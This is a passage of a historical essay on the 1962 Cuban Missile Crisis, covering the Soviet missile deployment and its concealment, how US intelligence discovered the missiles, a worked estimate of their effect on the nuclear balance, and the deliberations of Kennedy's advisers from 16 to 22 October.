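Only Moscow could order the use of the R-12s and R-14s. The ministry drafted an order allowing the commander in Cuba to use the tactical weapons if the Americans attacked and he could not reach Moscow, but Malinovsky never signed it. Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had given this permission orally. Historians still disagree about whether he did.

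The best account of the deployment is a report by the 51st Missile Division (1962), written that December by its commander, Major General Igor Statsenko. The first survey party landed on 12 July, and the first six R-12s reached the port of Casilda on 9 September. Five more shiploads brought the total to 42, including six training missiles, by 16 October. The R-12 warheads had arrived on 4 October. The R-14s were still at sea when Kennedy announced the blockade, and none reached Cuba. Their 24 warheads did arrive but stayed aboard ship.

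By late October there were about 42,000 Soviet troops on the island. Garthoff says that American intelligence put the number at 8,000 to 10,000.

Statsenko's men hid the missiles as they moved them. They unloaded only at night, with the ships and ports blacked out, and drove to the sites between midnight and five in the morning. Soviet soldiers wore Cuban uniforms and used memorized Spanish phrases, because their officers had forbidden them to give orders in Russian. Cuban troops staged road accidents and sent out decoy convoys. Statsenko counted only three Cubans, including Castro, who knew the secret at first. By the end there were 15.

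But the missiles were much harder to hide once they arrived. The palm trees that Khrushchev had counted on gave little cover. Statsenko's officers found them 12 to 15 meters apart, with crowns only three or four meters across, so they shaded about a sixteenth of the ground. The camouflage nets were the wrong color for the tropics. Heavy rain and humidity ruled out dugouts, so the men lived in rows of tents, which Statsenko called one of the main signs that gave the troops away. The launch pads needed crushed stone and concrete, which were also hard to hide. By Statsenko's account, the troops tried to conceal the sites but had poor equipment and too little time, though Heitchue writes that the Soviets made no attempt to hide them from the air.

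Statsenko's report is among more than 30 documents that the Russian defense ministry declassified in May 2022, although an English version had appeared in 2013. In a 2023 Foreign Affairs article that used the collection, Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok called the operation "a remarkably poorly thought-through gamble" that needed improbably good luck, a judgment quoted in the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*. Statsenko's complaints support it. The General Staff had picked launch areas with poor roads and little vegetation, and his surveyors had to examine 151 places on foot to find ten usable ones. His superiors twice rejected sites he thought better, once because they did not match the directive and once because they lay under an international air route.

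Even the cover stories for the first survey party conflicted. Pravda reported that its members were civil aviation specialists, but in Cuba they were presented as agricultural specialists. Nobody had told them of the change on the way, or told the Soviet embassy that they were coming, and they were stuck at Havana airport for three hours.

### How the fait accompli was meant to work

Khrushchev planned to reveal the missiles to Kennedy after the congressional elections of 6 November. Until then, the Soviet government would admit to sending arms but deny that any were offensive. The arms shipments provided cover, because one more Soviet freighter with military cargo would attract little notice. In September, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, assured Robert Kennedy and others that Cuba was getting only defensive weapons. Moscow had instructed him to say this without telling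 him about the missiles. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, knew about them but also denied that Cuba was getting offensive weapons. "And he was lying. And how!" Khrushchev told Novotny, adding that Gromyko had acted on the party's orders.

On 11 September Moscow said in a long public statement that the weapons had a defensive purpose. The CIA analysts thought the wording was deliberate. It could mislead the Americans while the work went on, and if they found the missiles anyway, Kennedy could use the same wording to justify accepting them.

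Khrushchev would then reveal the missiles and publish the treaty with Castro. Kennedy would no longer have an election to fight, and to get rid of the missiles he would have to attack weapons that might be fired at American cities. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he expected the Americans to think twice before attacking missiles that were ready to launch. If the Americans found the missiles before they were ready, Kennedy could bomb the sites at much less risk or stop the ships bringing the rest.

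The planned timetable was tight. Statsenko had until 1 November to get the R-12 regiments ready, but the R-14 sites would not all be finished until 1 January 1963. A disclosure in mid-November would therefore have shown Kennedy 24 working launchers and 16 mostly still under construction. In September the General Staff brought the deadlines forward, and crews began working day and night. They got all 24 R-12 launchers ready by 27 October, but the rush left much of the camouflage unfinished. Even then, most units would have needed 14 to 16 hours to fire, because their warheads were in a depot more than 100 kilometers away.

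Khrushchev may have thought his plan could succeed even if the Americans found the missiles early. The CIA analysts inferred that he expected a blockade at worst, followed by long negotiations during which his crews might finish the work. Writing without the Soviet records, they doubted that he had ever counted on secrecy, since he must have known that U-2s could photograph the large IRBM sites. But Biryuzov had told him that the missiles could be concealed, and the effort Statsenko's men put into hiding them suggests that the army believed Biryuzov.

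### The open treaty that Khrushchev refused

At the end of August, Castro sent Che Guevara and Emilio Aragonés to the Soviet Union to ask Khrushchev to publish the treaty at once. They argued that Cuba had every right to accept Soviet missiles and that secrecy would make a lawful agreement look like a plot. Khrushchev refused, and Aragonés later recalled him saying that he would send the Baltic Fleet if there was trouble.

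According to Garthoff, nobody in Moscow had seriously considered an open agreement with Cuba, even though the United States had made one with Turkey. Bundy and McNamara later agreed that Kennedy would have found an open deployment much harder to oppose, and perhaps impossible. On the Soviet side, Statsenko similarly advised that in future the army should make missiles ready only after an open military agreement with the host government.

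Khrushchev had reason to refuse, though. Announcing the treaty in the summer would have strengthened his legal case, but it would also have given Kennedy months to act before a single missile was ready, with an election coming and the American navy in control of the Caribbean. Khrushchev instead risked being discovered before the missiles were finished. When Kennedy found them, Khrushchev had neither a public treaty nor a finished force, and he told the Presidium on 22 October that this was the difficulty.

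Faits accomplis often work, but research on them helps explain why Khrushchev's plan was a poor bet. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), Dan Altman counted 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state simply seized territory, and 13 in which it gained territory through threats. He later argued that faits accomplis work best when they get around an opponent's red lines, especially lines that are vague, incomplete or hard to check. Alexander George and Richard Smoke similarly found in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974) that leaders try a fait accompli when they believe the defender has made no commitment to resist.

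The Berlin Wall, which went up overnight and breached no American commitment, fits this pattern well. The missiles fit it less well, because they took months to install and had to cross an ocean that the American navy controlled. In May, Khrushchev could still tell himself that Kennedy had not warned against them. By mid-September Kennedy had issued a warning that covered them almost exactly, and Khrushchev responded by speeding up the deployment.

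### How the Americans missed the missiles and then found them

The CIA noticed the build-up almost as soon as it began. In a review that November, *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, agency officer Richard Lehman (1962) wrote that the CIA had told Kennedy on 9 August that some 32 ships were involved and that at least half were probably carrying arms. But on 29 August the Pentagon's intelligence agency still thought the heavy shipping probably reflected trade.

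John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected from early August that missiles would follow. He had no direct evidence, because the missile units had barely left the Soviet Union. He reasoned that Soviet leaders knew they were behind in long-range missiles and could point to the American bases in Italy and Turkey as justification. On 29 August a U-2 photographed surface-to-air missile sites across western Cuba. Most officials thought these were there to defend the island, but McCone is supposed to have said, "They're putting them in to blind our reconnaissance eye."

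McCone's warnings also carried less weight because he was a conservative Republican in a Democratic administration and had suggested staging a fake provocation at Guantánamo as an excuse to overthrow Castro. He was also absent from Washington, which he had left on 23 August to get married, and he sent his warnings by cable from his honeymoon on the French Riviera.

While he was gone, the administration cut back the flights that could have proved him right. *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) reconstructs the decisions. The new anti-aircraft missiles could shoot down a U-2, and China had just brought down one with a Taiwanese crew. At a meeting on 10 September, Rusk argued that losing another over Cuba would cause an uproar at home and abroad. Bundy suspected that some officials wanted an incident and had asked beforehand whether anyone planning the flights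 might be trying to provoke one. The group replaced the one remaining September flight across Cuba with four shorter ones, two outside Cuban airspace and two that passed briefly over the center and east. None covered western Cuba, where most of the missiles were going. The CIA also called off flights whenever forecasters expected more than 25 percent cloud, which caused long delays in the autumn.

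On 19 September the intelligence agencies issued a formal estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because it had never taken such a risk. Analysts also assumed that if it did, it would finish the air defenses first. By then 14 R-12 missiles had arrived in Cuba. The analysts had wrongly assumed that Khrushchev would recognize, as they did, that the deployment was a bad gamble.

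They were also half right about the air defenses. Soviet crews had them ready by 1 October, but their superiors did not let the crews switch on their radars until 26 October. Statsenko could not understand the delay, because he thought the deployment needed closed airspace from the start. Moscow may have feared that shooting down a U-2 would bring on the confrontation too soon. Fear of the antiaircraft missiles still kept American pilots away for about five weeks without the crews firing a shot.

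Refugees and agents in Cuba kept reporting large missiles. The CIA had reason to be wary because earlier reports of missile bases had been false, but Keeley (2022) credits the accumulating new reports with prompting the flight that confirmed the missiles were there. Holland thinks this account makes the system look too good because it leaves out how hard McCone had to push for the flight. After returning to Washington, McCone saw a map showing how much of Cuba had not been photographed since August, and he took it to a heated meeting chaired by Robert Kennedy on 4 October. A U-2 did not fly over western Cuba until ten days later.

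Major Richard Heyser began crossing Cuba in a U-2 at 7:37 on the morning of 14 October, according to Kent (1972) in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*. The next day photo interpreters identified MRBMs near San Cristóbal, west of Havana. In Holland's account, a U-2 might have found equipment there as early as 17 or 18 September. Kennedy would then have faced a much smaller problem, with fewer than half the missiles in Cuba and no warheads. The Americans never found the warheads. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III* describes Kennedy repeatedly asking where they were without getting a definite answer.

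The Soviets did not know how the Americans had found out. Khrushchev told Novotny that West German intelligence might have tipped them off, and in December Statsenko still believed the Americans had no confirmation until low-flying aircraft photographed his units after 22 October. The last seven R-12s reached Mariel on 16 October, the day Kennedy saw the photographs. The first regiment was not ready to fire until 20 October, five days after the photo interpreters had found the missiles.

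## What the missiles did to the nuclear balance

On 16 October 1962, when Kennedy's advisers first argued about how much the missiles in Cuba mattered, the Soviet Union had about 42 missiles at home that could reach the United States. The 24 R-12 launchers planned for Cuba would increase that number by more than half. If Soviet bombers are also counted, the increase would be about 8 percent. The United States would still be ahead by more than ten to one.

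### The forces in October 1962

The fullest count is Robert Norris's *A Nuclear Order of Battle* (2012). For Soviet ICBMs, Norris relies on Sergei Karlov, a historian of the Soviet rocket forces, who found 36 R-16s and six older R-7s. Two R-7s were space launchers at Baikonur that crews fueled and fitted with warheads during the crisis. An R-7 took about twenty hours to prepare and could not stay ready for more than a day. An R-16 needed about three hours on an open pad and five to fifteen minutes in a silo.

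Norris puts 26 of the R-16s in silos, which seems too many. A later *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the State Department, put the number of working Soviet silos at only about 20 in October 1963, in a force of 105 to 120 launchers. If that is right, the Soviet Union could have fired fewer missiles quickly in 1962 than Norris's breakdown implies.

The CIA believed during the crisis that the Soviet Union had 60 to 65 operational ICBMs, about 50 percent more than Karlov's count of 42. This error was far smaller than the missile gap, but it made the missiles in Cuba look less important than they were. The 24 launchers there were an increase of 37 to 40 percent over the CIA's estimate, but 57 percent over Karlov's count.

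The threat from Soviet bombers is harder to assess. Norris counts about 160 that could carry some 270 weapons to the United States, and in September 1962 McNamara told a Senate committee that the Soviet Union could put about 200 bombers over North America. Norris thinks American and Canadian fighters, many armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles, would probably have stopped them all. That may be optimistic, since no one had tested such defenses in war and a single bomber could destroy a city. Norris counts no Soviet submarine missiles. The submarines had to come within a few hundred miles of the coast to fire, and their missiles played no part in the crisis.

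American forces more than doubled in readiness as commanders put them on alert.

| Forces able to reach the other side's homeland | United States, 19 October | United States, early November | Soviet Union, without Cuba |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 112 | 182 | 42 |
| Submarine missiles on alert | 48 | 112 | 0 |
| Strategic bombers | 653 | 1,479 | about 160 |
| Weapons on these forces | 1,470 | about 3,060 | 300–320 |

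Other American weapons in Europe, in the Pacific and on aircraft carriers bring Norris's total to about 3,500, or nearly twelve for every Soviet weapon. Gribkov, the Anadyr planner, recalled that Khrushchev and his advisers believed the United States led by about 17 to 1. Ray Cline, then a senior CIA official, later wrote that briefers told Kennedy the United States led by at least four to one in ICBMs and perhaps eight to one overall.

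### "Substantially" and "Not at all"

At their second meeting on 16 October, Kennedy's advisers knew of three missile sites in Cuba with four launchers each. Marshall Carter, the deputy director of the CIA, said the sites might eventually handle 16 or possibly 24 missiles, including a reload for each launcher.

University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* records Bundy asking how gravely the missiles changed the strategic balance, apart from what the group had already discussed. McNamara replied that he had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, much the same question that afternoon: "They said: 'Substantially.' My own personal view is: Not at all." Bundy seemed inclined to agree, adding, "Not so much." McNamara said the point was important, but Carter interrupted before he could explain it.

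General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave a more qualified answer than the one McNamara had reported. He said that, viewed cold-bloodedly, these were just a few more missiles aimed at the United States. But he added that they could become a rather important reinforcement of Soviet striking power, and that nobody knew how far the Soviet Union would go. Kennedy was closer to McNamara on the military question. He said the Soviets had "enough to blow us up now anyway."

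Carter told the meeting that the CIA's estimators had also expected no gain in the balance. He was partly wrong, because they had written in their estimate of 19 September that the Soviet Union could derive "considerable military advantage" from missiles in Cuba, though they thought it unlikely to send them. The editors of the transcript add that the lower-level experts at the State Department, in the armed forces, at the CIA and in McNamara's own office all wrote that the missiles would materially improve the Soviet position. McNamara was therefore disagreeing with civilian specialists as well as with the generals.

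He still thought the missiles were dangerous. Earlier in the meeting he had argued that once they were armed, attacking Cuba would be so dangerous that the United States would probably decide against it. Later he called the chance that crews would ready them before an American strike "a very very great danger to this coast." These views were consistent with his narrow claim that the missiles left the overall nuclear balance unchanged, because an unchanged balance would not protect Florida from a missile that survived an air strike.

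The intelligence specialists restated their position two days later in a *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, published by the State Department. They wrote that a mixed force of R-12s and R-14s would give the Soviet Union a significant ability to strike almost any target in the United States. They also pointed out that the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System could not warn of an attack from Cuba. The United States had built this network of northern radars, including one at Thule in Greenland, to detect missiles coming over the Arctic.

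According to a second *Joint Evaluation* in the State Department's collection, the specialists had identified sites for 24 launchers by 19 October, 16 for R-12s and eight for R-14s. That was twice as many as McNamara had known about when he said "Not at all." They expected each R-12 to carry a warhead of two to three megatons, when the real one was about one megaton. But they put its range at 1,020 nautical miles (about 1,170 ordinary miles), which is less than the 1,300 miles Norris gives.

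### A worked example

Suppose the Soviet Union had launched a surprise attack meant to destroy as many American nuclear weapons as possible on the ground. The example below counts what would have been left. It needs several assumptions, most of which favor the attacker:

- American forces are in their condition of 19 October, before the alert. They have 1,310 weapons on bombers, 112 on ICBMs and 48 on Polaris submarines at sea, which makes 1,470. Bombers that are not ready, and all shorter-range weapons overseas, count for nothing.
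- Soviet crews prepare every launcher without the Americans noticing, and all of them fire one missile at the same moment. There is no second salvo, because American analysts thought reloading would take four to six hours.
- Every missile works and destroys its target. Missiles in Cuba hit bomber bases, and missiles in the Soviet Union hit ICBM launchers, one for each missile.
- The bomber weapons are spread evenly over 76 bases, or about 17 to a base.
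- Missiles from Cuba land after about 13 minutes without radar warning and catch every bomber at the bases they hit. Bombers elsewhere escape, because Soviet ICBMs take about half an hour.
- Soviet bombers and submarines arrive too late to matter.

The number of bases comes from William Kaufmann, a strategist who advised McNamara. He calculated that 34 of the Strategic Air Command's 76 bomber bases were within range of the R-12s, and most of the rest within range of the R-14s. The example assumes all 76 were within range of one missile or the other. Steven Zaloga, a historian of Soviet missiles, found that the R-12s could reach 38 percent of the bases for B-52s, the main long-range bombers, but only 8 percent of those for Atlas ICBMs. Norris cites both calculations.

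| Soviet force | Missiles in the first salvo | Bomber bases hit without warning | American weapons left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missiles in Cuba | 42 | 0 | about 1,430 of 1,470 |
| 24 R-12 launchers in Cuba | 66 | 24 | about 1,010 of 1,470 |
| The full plan, with 16 R-14 launchers as well | 82 | 40 | about 740 of 1,470 |
| A larger force in October 1963, with 100 launchers in Cuba | 210 | 76 | about 110 of 1,560 |

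The last row is hypothetical. It assumes that the Soviet Union had 110 ICBMs at home by then, which is within the American estimate for that date, and that at least 42 of the launchers in Cuba were for R-14s, to cover the bases beyond the reach of the R-12s. Missiles not needed for the bomber bases are aimed at American ICBM launchers. The row keeps American forces at their October level except for ICBMs, which it raises to 200, roughly the number in service at the end of 1962. This understates American strength, because the United States was adding Minutemen quickly.

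Without Cuba, the Soviet Union could have destroyed about 3 percent of the ready American weapons in its first salvo. With 24 launchers in Cuba, it could have destroyed 31 percent, and with all 40, about half. These figures are upper limits. If half the missiles from the 24 launchers had failed or missed, about 1,220 American weapons would have survived instead of 1,010. Norris, drawing on Zaloga, says that only six to eight launchers were operational on 28 October, although Statsenko reported in December 1962 that all 24 had been ready. With eight launchers, about 1,290 weapons would have survived.

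A count of the command centers within range would mean little without knowing which commanders could have ordered retaliation on their own, but two examples show how the threat varied. The R-12s already in place could have reached Washington, and the president, in about 13 minutes. They could not have reached the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bomber force from near Omaha, almost 1,500 miles from the launch sites in western Cuba. The planned R-14s had a range of 2,800 miles, so the full deployment would have threatened both places.

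### The case for a large gain

The Joint Chiefs' one-word answer gives no reason, but the example suggests a possible one. Nearly nine-tenths of the ready American weapons were on bombers, whose safety depended on warning of an attack. Missiles fired from the Soviet Union took half an hour to arrive and passed in front of American radars, so they could not have caught many of the bombers on the ground. The missiles in Cuba could have avoided those radars and hit the bombers, which were the largest and most vulnerable part of the American force.

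Kahan and Long similarly write that the Soviets had "suddenly doubled" their capacity to deliver warheads against the United States by ballistic missile. That is right for the full plan, which would have raised the first salvo from 42 missiles to 82, but too high for the launchers actually in place.

The threat to command is another reason to think the gain was large. Defense Department officials drafted a review of the crisis that November, *Some Lessons from Cuba*, which the State Department has published. They listed a sudden increase in the ability to hit American nuclear forces in a first strike as one plausible Soviet aim, and they singled out "command and control." Even a large surviving force is of little use if no one is left to give it orders. An attack on Washington without warning might have killed the president and his successors together. The danger was limited, though, because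 since early 1961 the Strategic Air Command had kept a general and his staff airborne around the clock, ready to take over if its headquarters were lost.

The launchers were unprotected, and on 16 October Carter told Kennedy that ordinary rifle fire could damage the missiles. To some American officials, weapons that fragile seemed useful only for a first strike. Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter were strategists at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. In *Notes on the Cuban Crisis* (1962), they warned against reading so much into one type of weapon, because first-strike and second-strike capability belong to a country's forces as a whole.

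The Wohlstetters thought that even fragile missiles could have helped the Soviet Union deter an attack. An American president planning a first strike would have had to destroy the launchers in Cuba at the same time as the bombers and ICBMs in the Soviet Union, and a single surviving R-12 could have destroyed Washington, New Orleans or Dallas. Kahan and Long accept that the missiles would have complicated an American attack but call the improvement marginal because the launchers were so vulnerable. Their judgment seems right for 1962, when American aircraft could have bombed the sites from nearby bases within a day of an order. It would have become less true if Soviet crews had dispersed the mobile R-12s, which Taylor thought could be hidden under trees almost at once.

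### The case for little or no change

McNamara's answer makes most sense as a statement about retaliation. Even if every Soviet missile had worked perfectly, about 1,010 American weapons would have survived an attack by the force in place, and about 740 would have survived an attack by the full planned force. Either number was more than enough to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning country, so no Soviet leader could have expected to escape the consequences of ordering the attack. Even in the last row of the table, the 48 Polaris missiles at sea would have survived, because nothing in Cuba could reach them.

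The gap in radar coverage was also less useful to an attacker than it looks. If all the Soviet missiles were fired at once, as in the example, those from Cuba would have landed first. Their explosions would have warned bomber crews at the other bases about 17 minutes before the ICBMs arrived, and ready crews needed about 15. Soviet commanders could have delayed the missiles in Cuba so that everything landed together. But the northern radars would then have detected the ICBMs about 15 minutes before impact, roughly when the crews in Cuba were firing, which would have warned bombers everywhere. The Soviet Union could have surprised the bases it hit from Cuba, but it would have needed far more missiles there to surprise all the others as well.

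The Americans could also move their bombers. On 22 October, about two hours before Kennedy announced the discovery, the Joint Chiefs ordered the Air Force to disperse 183 B-47 bombers, and within 24 hours all of them had moved to 32 other airfields. B-52s flew 47,168 hours on airborne alert over the next month, an average of about 65 bombers in the air at any moment, each with at least two bombs. Seven Polaris submarines were on alert with 112 missiles. Together, the airborne B-52s and the submarines carried about 240 weapons that no missile in Cuba could reach, not counting ICBMs or bombers on the ground. These measures cost money and carried a risk of accidents, but they canceled much of the Soviet gain within days.

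American cities were already exposed to a Soviet first strike, which Kahan and Long estimate could have killed tens of millions of Americans even without the missiles in Cuba. In his speech of 22 October, Kennedy said Americans were used to living "on the bull's eye of Soviet missiles." Another missile aimed at a city from closer range made little difference to that city. Kahan and Long quote McNamara arguing early in the crisis that "a missile is a missile," wherever it comes from.

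McNamara was still defending his answer 25 years later. At a 1987 conference of former officials, which James Blight and David Welch recorded in *On the Brink* (1989), he recalled that the United States had had about 5,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300. He asked whether anyone could seriously believe that 340 Soviet warheads would have made a difference. His American figure is higher than Norris's 3,500 because many warheads belonged to forces that could not all have launched at once, but this hardly affects his argument.

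### Which missiles to count

McNamara's 340 is a fair count of the full Soviet plan, since 16 R-14 launchers and 24 R-12 launchers make 40. Those 40 launchers increased the number of Soviet weapons that could reach the United States by about 13 percent, and the number of missiles that could do so by 95 percent. McNamara compared totals because he cared about how much destruction each side could inflict, and on that measure the Soviet gain was small. Someone who cared about how many American bombers would get off the ground, or who expected the fighters to stop most of the Soviet bombers, would count only missiles and find a large gain.

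On the available evidence, McNamara was right that the missiles did not threaten the American ability to retaliate. But his answer that they changed the nuclear balance "Not at all" was too strong, because they would have given the Soviet Union its first serious means of destroying American bombers on the ground. The Chiefs' answer, "Substantially," is more accurate, provided it does not mean that a Soviet attack had become a reasonable choice.

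Much of the disagreement, though, was about future deployments. McNamara gave his answer when he knew of 12 launchers, and Taylor was already asking how many would follow. The Soviet Union had many more missiles it could send. In the September 1961 estimate published by the State Department, analysts expected the Soviet force of medium- and intermediate-range missiles to level off at 350 to 450 launchers. Norris counts more than 550 of these missiles by 1962, nearly all R-12s. Kahan and Long say Kennedy's officials were thinking of possibly hundreds of missiles in Cuba. A force of 100 would have used less than a fifth of the Soviet total, though it would have needed more R-14s than the 28 the Soviet Union had deployed by the middle of 1962.

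The missiles in Cuba also look less important over a longer period, because the Soviet Union was building ICBMs at home. The program had stalled in 1962, mainly for technical reasons, but by October 1963 American analysts estimated the force at 105 to 120 launchers, about 63 to 78 more than a year earlier. At that rate, the 40 launchers planned for Cuba equaled six to eight months of ICBM construction. Khrushchev would have gained the missiles in Cuba sooner, at much lower cost, and closer to their targets. But he would soon have as many additional missiles whatever happened in Cuba, and Kennedy had no practical way to stop him from building them on Soviet soil.

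## Why Washington would not accept the missiles, 16 to 22 October

Kennedy largely agreed with McNamara that the missiles made little military difference. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he told his advisers on the evening of 16 October, according to the University of Virginia Press transcript. But he had said publicly that he would not allow the missiles. If the Soviets put them in anyway and he did nothing, he said, "then I would think that our risks increase."

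Kennedy's advisers, the group later known as ExComm (the Executive Committee of the National Security Council), disagreed about the nuclear balance and about what to do next. By the end of 17 October they generally agreed that the missiles could not stay, though Kennedy's secret recordings show that different advisers stressed different reasons.

### The warnings of 4 and 13 September

In early September Kennedy had to say something about the antiaircraft missile sites that a U-2 had photographed in Cuba on 29 August. Kenneth Keating, a Republican senator from New York, was accusing him of hiding Soviet activity there. Kennedy had told the CIA to put the new evidence "in the box and nail it shut," but he expected it to leak within days. *The Presidential Recordings, John F. Kennedy, The Great Crises, Volume Two* (Naftali and Zelikow 2001) transcribes the two meetings on 4 September at which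 he and his advisers argued over a public statement.

In its draft, the State Department threatened "immediate and appropriate action" if the Soviet Union gave Cuba a significant offensive capability. McNamara objected that Cuba already had 16 MiG fighters, which someone could call offensive. He worried that Congress would use the promise to pressure the administration unless officials already knew how they would carry it out. Bundy said a preliminary study gave him the feeling that "we wouldn't have to act" even if nuclear missiles arrived. Rusk thought they would have to act, perhaps starting with a blockade.

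Robert Kennedy pushed hardest for a warning. He assumed that the Soviets would eventually bring in missiles or build a submarine base, and argued that doing so would be much harder once the president had ruled it out. Rusk feared that naming missiles would cause unjustified panic. He preferred general wording, which would let Khrushchev hold back without losing prestige. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, also warned against threatening to act over a particular weapon, but the president said he would name ground-to-ground missiles.

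The final text was a compromise. In his *Statement on Cuba* (1962), issued that evening, Kennedy said there was no evidence of offensive ground-to-ground missiles, Soviet bases or organized Soviet combat forces in Cuba, but added, "Were it to be otherwise, the gravest issues would arise." He was more definite on 13 September, saying in *The President's News Conference* (1962) that the United States would do whatever it had to to protect itself if Cuba became "an offensive military base of significant capacity for the Soviet Union." When a reporter asked how he would recognize such a change, he mentioned missiles again and added that if Cuba could carry out offensive actions against the United States, "the United States would act."

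At the same news conference Kennedy said an invasion was neither required nor justified, and he complained about "loose talk" of one. He had used his warnings to specify which weapons he would not accept, and this helped him resist critics' demands for action against the weapons already in Cuba. He probably did not expect to have to act on the warnings. He admitted on 16 October that few of his advisers had thought Khrushchev would send such missiles.

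### What the advisers thought was at stake

McNamara gave the plainest account of the broken commitment on 16 October, after Kennedy had left the room. "I don't think there is a military problem there," he said, and Bundy agreed. McNamara called it "a domestic political problem" instead, and explained it by repeating Kennedy's promise of 13 September almost word for word. Kennedy had promised to act but had not said how, so McNamara proposed a "little package" that would count as action. The United States would watch Cuba constantly, stop further offensive weapons at sea, and threaten the Soviet Union with a full nuclear strike if there was any sign that the missiles were about to be launched.

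This package would have left in place the missiles already in Cuba. Carter doubted it would satisfy anyone, because to the American people "action means military action, period." McNamara conceded the package did not look very acceptable, but told the others to wait until they had worked on the alternatives.

Soviet deception made the challenge seem more serious. Bundy read out Moscow's statement of 11 September that the Soviet Union had no need to base its rockets abroad. Earlier on the day Bundy read it, Khrushchev had assured the American ambassador in Moscow that he would do nothing to worsen relations before the November elections, an assurance Rusk called "completely hypocritical." Kennedy said that Khrushchev, not the United States, was "playing God," and that he could not think of so clear a Soviet provocation since the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949.

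The lies also gave Kennedy a better grievance than the shipments themselves. At the drafting meeting on 4 September he had pointed out that "the intervention is being invited." Castro had asked for Soviet help, so the shipments were hard to call aggression, and Kennedy cut the statement's reference to the Monroe Doctrine, the old American warning to European powers to keep out of the hemisphere. On 16 October Gilpatric remarked that the president's public case would be stronger if the Soviets had lied to him, and the group discussed getting Gromyko to repeat the denial when he visited the White House two days later.

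Gromyko was not told about the photographs. In *Cable from Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko on 18 October 1962 meeting*, he reported that he first passed on greetings from Khrushchev and his wife and then set out the Soviet position on Cuba.

Several advisers worried about how the missiles would look. Robert Kennedy imagined Castro threatening to fire them a year later if American troops went into Venezuela. "It makes them look like they're coequal with us," the president said. By "them" he seems to have meant the Cubans, since Dillon immediately added, "We're scared of the Cubans." The same worry applied to the Soviet Union. Edwin Martin, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America, said the psychological effect of having "sat back and let them do it to us" mattered more than the direct threat. Taylor thought missiles in Cuba would mean much more to Americans than the same missiles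 in the Soviet Union.

Kennedy did not at first see that the Soviet side faced the same problem. Later in the meeting, he illustrated Khrushchev's recklessness by saying it was as if the United States had suddenly put a large number of MRBMs in Turkey, which would be "goddamn dangerous." "Well, we did, Mr. President," Bundy replied. Kennedy said that was five years ago. He was right about when the missiles were offered, but the first Jupiter site in Turkey had become operational only seven months before the meeting.

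Concern for allies was a reason to remove the missiles but also a reason not to bomb them. In a memorandum quoted by Naftali and Zelikow, Dillon wrote that the Soviets had "initiated a test of our intentions" whose outcome could shape world events for many years. Friendly governments would presumably judge American resolve by that outcome. But Bundy, in the JFK Library transcript of the morning meeting on 16 October, expected Europeans to ask why Americans could not live with Soviet MRBMs when Europeans had to. Rusk feared that an air strike without warning could isolate the United States within NATO, as he thought had happened for a time during the Suez crisis of 1956. He also thought such a strike could help bring down one or more of about six Latin American governments, including Venezuela's and Guatemala's.

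The congressional elections were three weeks away. On 10 October Keating had told the Senate that the Soviets were building at least half a dozen missile sites in Cuba. Vice President Lyndon Johnson said on 16 October that "the country's blood pressure is up" and that people were frightened. Nobody on that day's recordings argued that Kennedy should act to win votes, but this is weak evidence that electoral motives were absent, because Kennedy knew the tape was running. In his memoir *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy recalled telling his brother that the president would have been impeached if he had not acted. A historian of the tapes, writing for the History News Network, argues that the book is not a reliable account of the ExComm meetings. The elections probably made it harder to consider doing nothing, but there is no good evidence that they determined Kennedy's decision.

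The advisers who saw little immediate military change had a better reason for thinking the missiles mattered, which was that more might follow. Kennedy said that once the missiles had warheads, attacking them would be "too much of a gamble." The Soviets would then, he said, build up their air bases in Cuba, "put more and more" there, and start to squeeze the United States in Berlin.

McCone took the same view in a paper he wrote the next day, available from Teaching American History as *Memorandum for Discussion During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). He predicted that the missile force and its defenses would both grow, because he could see no other reason for such elaborate air defenses. He wrote that the situation "cannot be tolerated." He thought the Soviets wanted to protect Cuba, strengthen their ability to strike the United States, impress other Latin American countries, and gain something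 to trade for American bases overseas and for Berlin.

McCone wanted to give Khrushchev and Castro 24 hours to start removing the missiles, along with the antiaircraft missiles, the Il-28 bombers and the MiG-21 fighters. These demands went well beyond what Kennedy had ruled out in September. If they refused, McCone wanted a massive "surprise" strike. The ultimatum would have removed most of the surprise, but he thought an attack without warning would leave the country living indefinitely with a "Pearl Harbor indictment."

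At the meetings on 17 October, McNamara and Gilpatric still played down the missiles' effect on the nuclear balance, and McCone and Taylor still disagreed with them. George Ball, the under secretary of state, also thought the MRBMs made little strategic difference, but he recommended a blockade that might eventually bring Castro down. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, came closest to dissent. He wanted Kennedy to make clear, before any military action, that missile bases anywhere were negotiable.

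On the morning of 18 October, analysts reported that they had found IRBM sites as well. The build-up that Kennedy had described two days earlier now seemed to be under way. McNamara called McCone to say he thought prompt and decisive action was necessary, and the Joint Chiefs unanimously supported a full invasion.

### The closing window for an air strike

At the first meeting on 16 October, McNamara asked the group to accept that any air strike must come before the missiles were operational. Once they were, he said, nobody could promise to destroy them all before Soviet crews fired some, and he expected "chaos" on part of the east coast if that happened. He said he would strongly advise against attacking if he saw a warhead at a site with a working launcher.

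Rusk was not sure that this was the critical point. He thought Soviet leaders would face a much larger decision than whether to use the missiles before losing them, because firing them would mean general nuclear war. McNamara answered that Washington did not know how Moscow communicated with the sites or who controlled the warheads. Only Moscow could in fact order the crews to fire the R-12s, as Rusk assumed. But McNamara could not have known this, and if he had trusted Soviet control and been wrong, an American city could have been destroyed.

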